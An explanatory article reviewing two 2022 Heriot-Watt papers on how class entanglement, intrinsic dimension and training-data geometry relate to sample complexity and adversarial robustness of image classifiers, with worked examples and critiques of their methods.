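# Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Daniel Kienitz on data geometry and adversarial robustness

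## The two papers and the problem they address

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier, such as a neural network that names the object in a photograph, to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Researchers have mostly looked for the causes of poor robustness in the networks and their training methods. In 2022, three computer scientists at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, Daniel Kienitz, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Michael Lones, published two papers in which they looked for part of the cause in the shape of the data.

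Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones published both papers in 2022. *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning* appeared in February at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Vancouver. It reports that the number of training examples a network needs depends mainly on how interleaved the classes are, and less on the number of independent ways in which the data vary. *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* appeared in December at the Asian Conference on Computer Vision (ACCV) in Macau. It uses only the training data to derive a size of change, R*, at which a robust classifier begins to need a more complicated boundary between its classes.

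### The authors and their earlier work

Komendantskaya works in verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, rather than running test cases to look for failures. She is a professor at Heriot-Watt and at the University of Southampton, and she set up Heriot-Watt's Lab for AI and Verification in 2019. Her selected publications, listed in *Ekaterina Komendantskaya*, go back to 2008 and deal largely with logic programming and proof assistants. The first on neural networks is a 2022 study of how to define robustness. The two papers with Kienitz and Lones are not on the list, and they are unusual for her because they do not verify any network.

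She also leads AISEC (AI Secure and Explainable by Construction), a project funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public body. Its investigators are computer scientists and a legal theorist from Heriot-Watt, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. The AISEC team page lists Kienitz as a PhD student who, "although not officially funded by the AISEC grant", brought "expertise in machine learning and computational geometry" to the project. However, the ACCV paper acknowledges the grant's support for both Kienitz and Komendantskaya. That paper's method can fairly be called computational geometry, the study of algorithms for points and shapes, because it uses distances between training examples and the shapes that their neighbours span.

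Lones, an associate professor in 2022 and now a professor, works on machine learning and optimisation. *Prof. Michael Lones* lists dependability, robustness and reproducibility as research interests, along with applications in medicine and biology. Outside this collaboration, Lones wrote *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), which catalogues common mistakes in machine learning research for academic readers.

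Kienitz and Komendantskaya had already written together on verification. In *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, an invited talk at the PPDP symposium on declarative programming, Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020) proposed a cycle of training and verification in which engineers may replace a network that is hard to verify with another that classifies about as well. Later that year, at the APLAS symposium on programming languages, Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020) presented two software libraries in *Neural networks, secure by construction*. The libraries let a programmer state in a network's type that it is "robust against adversarial attacks", but they found that the automatic solvers that check this could not handle networks of the size required.

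In both papers, someone has to specify how large a change the network should withstand. The user chooses that number in the 2020 paper, while the ACCV paper examines which values make sense for a given dataset.

### Classifiers, boundaries and distances

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 coordinates. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes.

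The simplest boundary is flat. For example, a classifier for inputs with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, might compute the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and answer "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Its boundary is the straight line where the score is zero. With three coordinates, a flat boundary is a plane, and the general term for any number of coordinates is a hyperplane. Deep networks can produce boundaries with many bends, and Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones measure a boundary's complexity by the number of flat pieces in it.

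An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that it lands on the wrong side of the network's decision boundary. Szegedy and others made the founding observation in 2013, when they found that changes too small to see in an image could alter the answer of an otherwise accurate network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), by Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues including Komendantskaya, gives the example of a car whose vision system fails to recognise a pedestrian, and describes the problem as unresolved. Manino's lecture slides, *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (2026), still begin from the fact that networks are not robust to small changes in their input.

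Researchers mostly use two norms to measure how slight a change is. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. If an attacker moves a point by 0.3 in one coordinate and 0.4 in the other, the ℓ2 norm of the change is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4.

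The choice of norm hardly matters in two dimensions but matters a great deal in images. In a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 in both norms. The faint change across the whole picture is therefore ten times smaller than the single-pixel change in the ℓ∞ norm, but nearly three times larger in the ℓ2 norm. A statement that a classifier withstands changes "up to 0.5" means nothing until the norm is known. R* is an ℓ2 distance, so Kienitz and colleagues have to convert it before comparing it with perturbation sizes in the ℓ∞ norm.

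The distance from an input to the decision boundary is its margin, and a classifier is robust at that input if the margin is large. In the cat-and-dog classifier, the point (3, 1) has a score of 8. The smallest change in ℓ2 norm that reaches the boundary is (−0.96, −1.28), which brings the score to zero and has a norm of 1.6. Any smaller change leaves the point classified as a cat.

### Robust training and robustness guarantees

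Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal weights so as to lower its loss, a number that grows as the network's answers on the training examples get worse. Robust training asks for the right answer on the example and on everything near it. The standard method, adversarial training, replaces the loss at each example with the worst loss anywhere in a ball around it. In symbols, with weights θ, training examples xᵢ, labels yᵢ, loss L and perturbation size δ, the aim is to

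minimise over θ the sum over i of: max { L(f_θ(xᵢ + v), yᵢ) : ‖v‖ ≤ δ }.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice training uses an attack to approximate it. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly makes the small change to the pixels that would raise the loss fastest and moves the result back into the ball if it falls outside. The training program then updates the weights to lower the loss at the point where the attack ended. The label yᵢ stays the same throughout, which assumes that every point in the ball belongs to the same class as the example at its centre. Much of the ACCV paper concerns how large δ can be before this assumption, which seems safe for small δ, becomes false.

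A network trained this way has withstood one kind of attack, but a different attack may still succeed. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that stronger attacks broke most proposed defences shortly after publication, and that PGD training was the method researchers still trusted most.

A robustness guarantee is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the label of a given input. Suppose an attacker tries a thousand random changes of length 1.5 on the point (3, 1) in the cat-and-dog example, and the classifier still labels it a cat every time. This is evidence of robustness but not a proof, because infinitely many changes remain untested. The proof comes from bounding the change in the score, which is 8 at this point. A change (v₁, v₂) moves the score by 3v₁ + 4v₂, whose absolute value is at most 5 times the ℓ2 length of the change. A change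 of length 1.5 or less therefore lowers the score by at most 7.5, so the score stays positive and the label stays the same.

For a deep network no such line exists, so a program called a verifier has to do the checking. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a verifier as receiving a condition on the inputs (say, all images within δ of this one) and a condition on the outputs (the label is still "cat"), then either finding a counterexample or proving that there is none. The main obstacle is scale. In their 2020 talk, Komendantskaya and colleagues calculated that a modest network for reading handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and ten outputs, has 101,770 parameters. They considered this too many for any SMT solver, a general-purpose program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold together. Specialised verifiers have multiplied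 since. Cordeiro and colleagues count more than a dozen, with an annual competition that began in 2020.

A successful proof covers one input and one value of δ, and it shows only that the label stays constant within the ball. If the ball is large enough to include images that should have a different label, or that show nothing recognisable, the verifier will still return a proof, even though the label is wrong for those images.

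### What was puzzling in 2022

Kienitz and colleagues begin the ACCV paper with the drawbacks of robust training. The best known is that a robustly trained network makes more errors on unaltered inputs than the same network after standard training. They cite six earlier works for this and add that every family of robust training methods in their survey had shown worse generalisation as robustness increased.

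Robust training also seemed to need more data. In learning theory, a learner's sample complexity is the number of training examples that suffices, with high probability, to bring its error within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable. In the experiments of the AAAI paper, it is the number of examples at which a network reaches a set accuracy on the test data. Schmidt and others had proved in 2018 that, for data from a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds of points), robust learning has a higher sample complexity than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. Bhattacharjee and others found in 2021 that, when a single hyperplane can separate the classes, the sample complexity of robust classification grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while that of ordinary classification does not. These theorems about idealised data make it plausible that robust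 training on photographs needs more data, but they do not establish how much more.

The third drawback was the size of the networks. Work by Nakkiran in 2019 suggested that they need greater capacity, meaning the ability to represent more complicated functions.

Several of the researchers behind these findings suspected a common cause: robust training requires a more complex decision boundary. A straight line can separate two classes and classify every training example correctly while running very close to some of them. If the line must also miss a disc of radius δ around each example, shifting it away from one disc may push it into another. When the radius is large enough, no straight line can avoid every disc, although a bent one might. A bent boundary has more pieces, so a network needs more capacity to represent it and probably more examples to find it.

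This explanation was a conjecture. Another line of work, which Kienitz and colleagues also review, suggests that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can erase, and because they tend to learn simple patterns even where more complex ones would predict better. The two explanations are compatible, since a network that relies on simple, fragile patterns will draw a simple boundary close to the data, and making the network robust would then require a more complex boundary.

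The two Heriot-Watt papers address different parts of the conjecture. The AAAI paper studies ordinary learning and contains no robustness experiment. Kienitz and colleagues vary the data, train networks in the standard way and count the examples needed. They find that classes which need a more complex boundary also need more examples. The ACCV paper makes the connection to robustness by arguing that the boundary must become more complex beyond a certain perturbation size. It cites the AAAI paper and two older theoretical works for the claim that a more complex boundary requires more data.

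That further step is an inference. In the AAAI experiments the boundary is complex because the classes are interleaved, whereas in robust training the extra complexity comes from requiring every point in the ball around an example to have that example's label. Adversarial training also generates altered examples as it runs, which standard training does not, so the same increase in boundary complexity might not require the same number of new examples in both cases.

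## Manifold entanglement and intrinsic dimension

In the AAAI paper, Kienitz and colleagues compare three properties of a dataset that might raise its sample complexity: its intrinsic dimension, its extrinsic dimension and the entanglement of its classes. Two spirals on a sheet of paper illustrate the differences between these properties.

A manifold is a shape that looks like ordinary flat space from close up, as a curve looks like a straight line and the surface of the Earth looks like a plane. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to fix a position on it, and its extrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates of the space that contains it. A spiral drawn on a sheet of paper has intrinsic dimension 1, because the distance along the spiral fixes a position on it, and extrinsic dimension 2, because a position on the paper takes two coordinates. For photographs, the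 extrinsic dimension is the number of pixels times the number of colour channels, while the intrinsic dimension is the number of ways in which the pictures vary, such as the lighting or the pose of the object. Researchers commonly assume that photographs lie near a manifold of low intrinsic dimension, partly because pixels chosen at random almost never form a picture of anything.

The examples of two classes might lie on two intertwined spirals, one for each class. If the spirals are short, a straight line separates them. As they wind further around each other, the boundary has to curl between them and needs more straight segments. Kienitz and colleagues define entanglement as the number of connected hyperplanes needed to separate the classes perfectly, which in two dimensions are line segments. Extra winding raises the entanglement but doesn't change the intrinsic or ambient dimension, since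 the data are still two curves in a plane.

### Why researchers had looked to intrinsic dimension

Learning theory gave good reason to expect intrinsic dimension to matter. Narayanan and Niyogi's *On the sample complexity of learning smooth cuts on a manifold* (2009) bounded the number of examples a learner needs when a smooth boundary divides a manifold into two classes. They describe how tightly the boundary curves by a length τ, which is the radius for a circular boundary and infinite for a flat one. Their bound grows with the number of small balls that fit into the manifold without overlapping. Once the boundary curves more tightly than the manifold, the radius of those balls shrinks in proportion to τ.

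Halving the radius of the balls multiplies the number that fit by about 2^d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. A boundary that curves twice as tightly therefore roughly doubles the bound when d is 1, but multiplies it by about a thousand when d is 10. The bound does not depend on the extrinsic dimension. It is an upper limit, but Narayanan and Niyogi also construct a case in which some dependence on the number of balls is unavoidable. A year later, Narayanan and Mitter studied a related problem, fitting a manifold to data, in *Sample Complexity of Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*. Their bound similarly grows exponentially with intrinsic dimension but only polynomially with curvature, and does not depend on extrinsic dimension.

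Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of real image datasets from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In a space of d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^d, so comparing the distances to nearer and farther neighbours gives an estimate of d. Using 3 to 20 neighbours, they obtained 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST (handwritten digits), 9 to 19 for SVHN (photographed house numbers), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose pictures each consist of 150,528 numbers.

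Pope and colleagues then measured sample complexity, the number of examples a classifier needs to reach a given test error. They produced images of two dog breeds with a generative network, which turns a list of numbers into a picture, and let 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the numbers vary. The classifier needed more examples when more numbers varied. Resizing the pictures, from 16 to 256 pixels a side, made little difference. On pairs of classes from the four real datasets, sample complexity mostly rose with estimated dimension, although some of the curves crossed when there were few examples.

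The real datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, differ in more than dimension. If the dataset with fewer dimensions also has the simpler boundary, either property could explain why it is easier to learn. The dog pictures have a similar problem, because letting more numbers vary makes both breeds more diverse and may also interleave them more, but nobody measured whether it does. Pope and colleagues themselves concluded that dimension is not the only feature of the data that matters, and named class separation as another candidate.

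Kienitz and colleagues object that the earlier study covered only datasets with constant, high entanglement. That isn't quite right, since it also included MNIST, which a linear classifier handles well. It would be more accurate to say that entanglement and intrinsic dimension were confounded in that study.

### Measuring entanglement

Nobody can count the hyperplanes for real photographs, because that would require a perfect classifier. Kienitz and colleagues therefore use two proxies that only rank datasets by entanglement. One is the accuracy of a linear support vector classifier, which must separate the classes with a single hyperplane. The lower its accuracy on two classes of equal size, the more entangled the classes presumably are.

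The other stand-in is the curvature of a trained network's decision boundary. Kienitz and colleagues find points on the boundary by searching along the straight line between two examples of different classes for the place where the predicted label switches. At 500 such points, they compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the network's decision function. Larger singular values of the Hessian mean stronger curvature.

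They applied both measures to pairs of similar-looking classes: the digits 8 and 9 in MNIST and SVHN, ankle boots and sneakers in FASHION (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. By both measures, MNIST was the least entangled, followed by FASHION, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

Kienitz and colleagues add that Pope and colleagues found the same order for intrinsic dimension. This holds for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, but Pope and colleagues did not estimate it for FASHION in their 2021 study. The order also depends on the estimator. A method that uses only the two nearest neighbours gives 15 dimensions for MNIST, 11 for CIFAR-10 and 7 for SVHN. Pope and colleagues distrust that method because it failed on generated images whose maximum dimension they knew.

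Neither stand-in counts hyperplanes. A boundary that is straight except for a hundred tiny teeth needs hundreds of segments, even though a single line classifies almost everything correctly. Four equal clusters at the corners of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label, need only a few segments, but no single line classifies more than three of the clusters correctly. The networks in the paper use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. These networks compute functions made of flat pieces, so the second derivatives in the Hessian are zero wherever they exist. The non-zero values must come from a smooth function applied on top or from a numerical approximation, and the paper does not specify which.

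Kienitz and colleagues' further inference that many SVHN and CIFAR-10 images lie near the boundary is doubtful. They drew it because the linear classifier became much more accurate after they discarded a large random share of the images. But in a space with 3,072 coordinates, a hyperplane can separate up to 3,073 points in general position whatever their labels. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images of cats and dogs, so a random 30% of them would almost certainly be separable even with random labels. This objection does not undermine the ranking of the full datasets, since CIFAR-10 comes out harder than MNIST despite having more coordinates.

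### Spirals and steps

To separate the causes, Kienitz and colleagues built data in which they could change each property on its own. One family consists of the intertwined spirals, at five rotations from 1.0 to 2.0. In the other, a staircase divides a square into two classes. A staircase of level s has 2s − 1 connected segments, so levels 1 to 5 have 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

They raised the intrinsic dimension by adding coordinates filled with random numbers between 0 and 1, unrelated to the label. They raised the extrinsic dimension by adding coordinates filled with zeros. They then multiplied the data by a random orthogonal matrix. This rotates the dataset so that no coordinate is zero for every point, but leaves all distances unchanged. None of these steps adds a bend to the boundary. Five levels of entanglement, eleven intrinsic dimensions and eleven extrinsic dimensions make 605 combinations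 for each family. They trained a fully connected network for each combination and measured its sample complexity.

Three regressions summarise the results. The additive one gives each property a single coefficient:

examples needed = α × entanglement + β × intrinsic dimension + γ × extrinsic dimension + constant.

Another adds the products of each pair of properties, so that the effect of one can depend on another. The last treats each level of entanglement as a separate category with its own slope for intrinsic dimension. Adding up the coefficients of this level-by-level regression gives the cost of one more intrinsic dimension at each level:

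| Rotation of spirals | Extra examples per intrinsic dimension | Segments in staircase | Extra examples per intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.07 | 1 | 2.84 |
| 1.25 | 0.23 | 3 | 7.15 |
| 1.50 | 1.35 | 5 | 6.10 |
| 1.75 | 15.77 | 7 | 7.00 |
| 2.00 | 32.86 | 9 | 7.66 |

For the spirals, an extra dimension raises the number of examples needed by almost nothing when the classes are easy to separate and by about 33 when they are most entangled. The additive regression explains 55% of the variation in the number of examples (measured by R²), the regression with product terms 72%, and the level-by-level regression 88%. These results are the paper's best evidence that entanglement and intrinsic dimension have to be considered together. They agree in direction with Narayanan and Niyogi's bound, in which curvature and dimension compound, but they do not test the bound's exponential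 growth because the regressions fit straight lines.

The interaction is much weaker for the staircases. The number of extra examples needed for each added dimension more than doubles between one segment and three, then stays at around 7. Modelling the levels separately raises R² only from 0.82 to 0.86. This number seems to depend on whether a single straight line is enough, rather than on how many bends there are beyond that.

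### Does entanglement matter most?

Kienitz and colleagues conclude that sample complexity depends primarily on entanglement and only secondarily on intrinsic dimension. For the spirals, the additive regression gives entanglement a coefficient of 167.87 and intrinsic dimension one of 10.06. Comparing these coefficients directly exaggerates the difference, because one unit of rotation covers the whole range tested, while one unit of dimension covers a tenth of the range.

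A fairer comparison multiplies each coefficient by its range, which Kienitz and colleagues do not do. Going from the least to the most entangled spirals raises the number of training examples needed by about 168, and going from the lowest to the highest intrinsic dimension raises it by about 101. For the staircases the figures are 109 and 62. Entanglement still has the larger effect, but by a factor of about 1.7 rather than 17. Even this factor depends on the ranges the experimenters chose, because there is no natural way to equate a turn of a spiral with an extra dimension.

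The averages also obscure how the two properties interact in the spirals. In the level-by-level regression, going from the lowest to the highest rotation raises the number of examples needed by only about 9 when the intrinsic dimension is 1, but by about 337 when it is 11. Going from 1 to 11 dimensions adds less than one example at the lowest rotation and about 329 at the highest. Each property has little effect when the other is low, so it makes little sense to ask which matters more. The staircases support the paper's ranking better, because nine segments require about 94 more examples than one even before any noise dimensions are added.

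The extrinsic dimension had no significant effect for the spirals, as theory predicts. But for the staircases, each empty coordinate unexpectedly reduced the number of examples needed by 1.75, a statistically significant effect. Kienitz and colleagues suggest that the shape of the staircase data may be responsible and leave the question for future work. Padding and rotation preserve every distance between points, so the explanation must also involve how the network trains on longer inputs.

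### Cats, dogs and house numbers

With real images, Kienitz and colleagues could lower the entanglement but not raise it. They trained a network and computed how steeply the loss changes when the pixels of each training image change. A steep gradient suggests that the image is close to the boundary. They replaced the images with the steepest gradients with randomly chosen images from the interior of each class, plus some Gaussian noise. They replaced 50% of the images in one version of the data and 90% in another, and compared both with the original. They tested each of the three versions with nine amounts of added noise, from 0 to 150 dimensions, giving 27 observations each for SVHN (8 against 9) and CIFAR-10 (cat against dog).

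The outcome is the share of the available training examples that a convolutional network needs. In the additive regressions, going from 90% of the images replaced to the original images raises that share by about 8 percentage points for SVHN and 10 for CIFAR-10, while adding 150 noise dimensions raises it by only 1 or 2. Entanglement therefore has a larger effect than dimension, and the difference is clearer than in the artificial data. On the original images, however, adding the 150 dimensions raises the share by about 4.5 points in both datasets. It has no significant effect when half or more of the images have been replaced.

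The evidence for an interaction is weaker for CIFAR-10. In the regression with products, the coefficient for entanglement times dimension is 0.0003 with a standard error of 0.0002, which is not statistically significant. The interaction is significant only in the level-by-level regression, which fits six coefficients to 27 observations.

A bigger worry is that replacing boundary images changes the variety of the training set as well as its entanglement. Images with steep gradients include unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, and their replacements are noisy copies of typical images. After 90% replacement, the training set is far less varied, and a network might need fewer examples for that reason alone. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen images would show how much of the effect comes from the loss of variety.

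### Dimension and robustness

A property that does not affect sample complexity could still affect robustness, because sample complexity concerns errors on inputs that resemble the training data, whereas an attacker can also move inputs off the data manifold. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates but perhaps 13 to 26 intrinsic dimensions. The training images therefore hardly vary in about 3,000 directions, and they do little to determine where the decision boundary should lie in those directions.

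Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the effect of extrinsic dimension by shrinking the same photographs to four sizes, from 400 pixels a side down to 64. They trained 192 networks on three datasets, with and without defences, and measured the smallest distortion that made each network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust networks, this distortion was about 6 to more than 20 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64.

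That distortion is a mean squared error per pixel value. The largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total ℓ2 length of the change rises with image size, from about 2.0 to 5.2 on their food photographs. But distances between the photographs grow roughly sixfold over the same range, so the change becomes smaller relative to those distances. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

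The dimension that matters may instead belong to the network rather than the data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident. One of their measures, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which a set of points varies substantially. For a CIFAR-10 network with no robustness, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. A nearest-neighbour estimate gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the images.

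If a network accepts inputs spread across almost every direction as "cat", any picture of a dog is likely to be close to one of them. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the set of accepted inputs had a lower dimension in more robust networks. Even in the most robust networks, the set had a participation ratio of about 250. The CIFAR-10 networks were all built for the same images, so the dimension of the data cannot explain why some are more robust than others.

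The sampling method may partly explain the correlation. The samples start as random noise, which varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. A fragile network becomes confident after a small adjustment, so its samples keep most of that variation, while a robust network requires a larger adjustment, which removes more of it. This alone could lower the measured dimension for robust networks.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) also provide some evidence on the separation of classes in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They trained each hidden layer to keep examples of the same class close together relative to those of other classes. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, these networks lost accuracy more slowly than conventionally trained ones under random noise and a simple one-step attack. However, this training changes how the classes are arranged inside the network, not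 in the data.

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, measured separation in the data themselves. For two classes, their "label sharpness" is one divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels, estimated from a sample of 1,000. Label sharpness differs from entanglement, since two parallel lines can be very close and still need only one hyperplane to separate them. Across eleven datasets, seven of them medical, networks trained on datasets with higher label sharpness were more vulnerable to a one-step attack. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.77, depending on the network and the size of the attack. Medical scans differ from everyday photographs in many other ways, so the correlations do not establish that the small distances cause the vulnerability.

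## When robust training needs a more complex decision boundary

In the ACCV paper, Kienitz and colleagues use R for the smallest distance between two training examples of different classes, which is the distance that underlies label sharpness. If every training example has a ball of radius less than 0.5R around it, balls of different classes never overlap, so some classifier is right everywhere in every ball. But R alone doesn't determine how many flat pieces that classifier's boundary needs, so they add a second distance, R*, which depends on where an example's neighbours lie relative to each other.

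### Deriving R*

Let d be the extrinsic dimension, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. For a training example x′ and one other class, the derivation has four steps:

1. Find the d training examples of the other class that are nearest to x′ in the ℓ2 norm. Let r be the distance to the nearest of them.
2. Separate x′ from these neighbours with one hyperplane. This is always possible for d + 1 points in general position.
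3. Form the convex hull of the neighbours, which consists of all their weighted averages. Find the point x̄′ on the hull that is closest to x′, and let r′ be its distance from x′.
4. Compare r′ with 0.5r.

If all the neighbours lie on one side of a hyperplane, so does their whole hull, including x̄′. Robust training with δ of at least r′ requires x̄′ to have the same label as x′, so no single hyperplane can classify both x̄′ and the neighbours correctly. When r′ is less than 0.5r, there is a range of perturbation sizes for which the ball around x′ does not overlap the neighbours' balls, but one hyperplane cannot separate them. Kienitz and colleagues call x̄′ locally critical in that case, and globally critical if r′ is also less than 0.5R.

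With more than two classes, the procedure runs once for each of the other classes and keeps the smallest r′. R* is the smallest r′ in the whole training set, just as R is the smallest r.

Using d neighbours is a compromise. With more than d, one hyperplane might fail to separate the classes even on unperturbed data. With fewer, the hull shrinks and the distance to it grows, so the method can miss critical points. When Kienitz and colleagues used only two neighbours on CIFAR-10, R* rose from 0.58 to 2.31 and every critical point disappeared. But CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so using d = 3,072 neighbours takes in 61% of the other class, and the hull is hardly local.

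A support vector classifier computes the projection. It finds the hyperplane that separates two sets of points with the widest margin on each side. Here one set contains only x′, so the hyperplane lies halfway between x′ and x̄′. The program projects x′ onto the hyperplane, then continues the same distance past it to reach x̄′. The distance r′ is therefore twice the margin.

### A worked example

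In two dimensions, suppose the neighbours are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the example is at (0, 0.4). The hull is the segment between the neighbours, and its closest point to the example is (0, 0), so r′ = 0.4. The distance from the example to either neighbour is r = √(1 + 0.16) ≈ 1.08, so 0.5r is about 0.54. Since r′ is less than 0.5r, the point (0, 0) is locally critical.

At δ = 0.45 the three balls are disjoint, but the ball around the example contains (0, 0), which lies between the neighbours, so no straight line can put (0, 0) on one side and both neighbours on the other. A V made of two straight pieces is enough. With its tip at (0, −1.05) and arms of slope ±2.5, it stays about 0.54 away from all three points, which is more than δ.

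A single line fails once δ exceeds 0.2, well before it reaches 0.4. Robust training puts balls around the neighbours as well as the example, so all three points can move. The best single line is the horizontal one at height 0.2, which is 0.2 away from each point. Above δ = 0.2, the example can move down and the neighbours up until no single line separates them. The exact threshold for an example and its neighbours is therefore 0.5r′, the margin of the support vector classifier. A perturbation size of r′ is sufficient to require a second piece, but smaller ones can require it too.

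Kienitz and colleagues note that one hyperplane remains sufficient below 0.5r′, but they define critical points by r′, which affects their results. MNIST has no critical points by their definition, yet its 0.5R* is 0.83 and its 0.5R is 1.20. For any δ between those values, at least one MNIST example needs a bent boundary to separate its ball from its neighbours' balls.

### From one example to the whole boundary

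The geometry above concerns d + 1 points at a time. To extend it to a whole dataset, Kienitz and colleagues assume that a more complex boundary around one example makes the overall boundary more complex. They acknowledge that they can't verify this without knowing the optimal boundary.

Exceeding R* doesn't always require a boundary with more pieces, even with only four points. Add (0, −0.4) to the worked example, with the same label as (0, 0.4). One line can no longer separate the classes even without perturbations, so an accurate boundary already needs two pieces. A narrow V with its tip at (0, −10), passing through (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), separates them. It stays more than 0.47 away from all four points, so it is also robust at δ = 0.45. R* is still 0.4, but exceeding it adds no pieces because the boundary already bends in the right place. Classifying photographs already requires heavily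 bent boundaries, so the same could often happen there.

The argument also assumes that x̄′ belongs to the class of x′. On CIFAR-10, most of the globally critical points are blurred pictures with no recognisable object, so Kienitz and colleagues treat R* as a limit on sensible perturbation sizes. The true class of x̄′ determines whether the bend is worth having, but it hardly affects the number of pieces. Robust training with δ ≥ r′ requires the network to give x̄′ the label of x′ whatever the picture shows, and the network needs the bend to do so.

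Finally, they assume that networks do not "merely" memorise the projected points, for example by enclosing each one in a small island, because earlier studies found connected decision regions containing all the examples of a class. An island would need more pieces than a bend (at least three lines in the plane), so memorisation would still require a more complex boundary. But it would weaken the connection with learning, since a patch around one training example contributes little to the classification of new images.

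There is good evidence that adversarial training involves memorisation. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that deep networks can fit adversarial examples even when the labels are random. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, note that on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks commonly classify more than 80% of unaltered test images correctly but only about 50% under attack.

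They prove that a network can reach this state by adding to an ordinary classifier a correction for the ball around each training example. For N examples with D coordinates, this takes only about N × D extra parameters. In the worst case, a classifier that is also robust on new images needs a number of parameters exponential in D. Such memorisation is possible even when each class's region is connected, because a correction can be a bulge attached to the rest of its class.

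### The thirteen robust networks

Kienitz and colleagues also looked for the extra complexity in trained networks. They took thirteen robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection, and trained each architecture from scratch on the original images without robust training. Of the 450,000 pairings of a CIFAR-10 training image with another class, 132 are globally critical points. For each of these points, they checked whether a network gave x̄′ the same label as x′.

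The robust version of the model by Rebuffi and others kept the label at 94% of the points, and the retrained version at 50%. The robust version kept the label more often in all thirteen pairs, but the gap varied. For a model by Modas and others, Kienitz and colleagues report 68% against 60%. The averages are 83% and 54%. Most of the robust models were also less confident at these points, which seems appropriate because the pictures don't show anything in particular.

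Kienitz and colleagues conclude that robust models learn more complex boundaries, but they infer this from predictions without counting boundary pieces. Robust training teaches a network to keep the same label close to a training image, so a robust network should do well on this test whatever the rest of its boundary looks like. The inference also requires the network to label all 3,072 neighbours correctly, which needs checking because robust networks make more errors than ordinary ones. Even if the network passes the test and labels every neighbour correctly, the result shows only that the boundary bends near x̄′, and it may have fewer bends elsewhere.

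In the supplement's tables, the robust model has fewer class changes at the locally critical points than the retrained one in all thirteen pairs. For the Rebuffi model, the label changes at 35% of these points in the robust version and 70% in the retrained one. The supplement's text states the opposite, that robust models predict more class changes, "and thus having a more complex decision boundary". This is probably a mistake, because the main argument depends on the result in the tables.

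Another comparison in the supplement uses DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters a network's answer. For a perfectly robust network, that change should point from x′ towards x̄′. The two directions agreed more often in the robust models than in the retrained ones. This suggests that the hulls influence where robust boundaries lie, but like the label test, the comparison does not count pieces.

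### Counting the pieces

Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, did count them, and found fewer after robust training. Their method rewrites a ReLU network as the difference of two convex functions made of flat pieces, from which an algorithm can list every piece of the boundary. It is far too slow for image classifiers, so they used data with two coordinates and networks with two hidden layers. They trained ten networks for each combination of data and training method:

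| Training method | Boundary pieces, spirals | Boundary pieces, Gaussian clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 377 | 43 |
| With random noise | 272 | 41 |
| Adversarial | 259 | 36 |

On the spirals, adversarial training also raised test accuracy from 93.6% to 99.4%. The boundary from ordinary training had many unnecessary wiggles, and adversarial training removed them.

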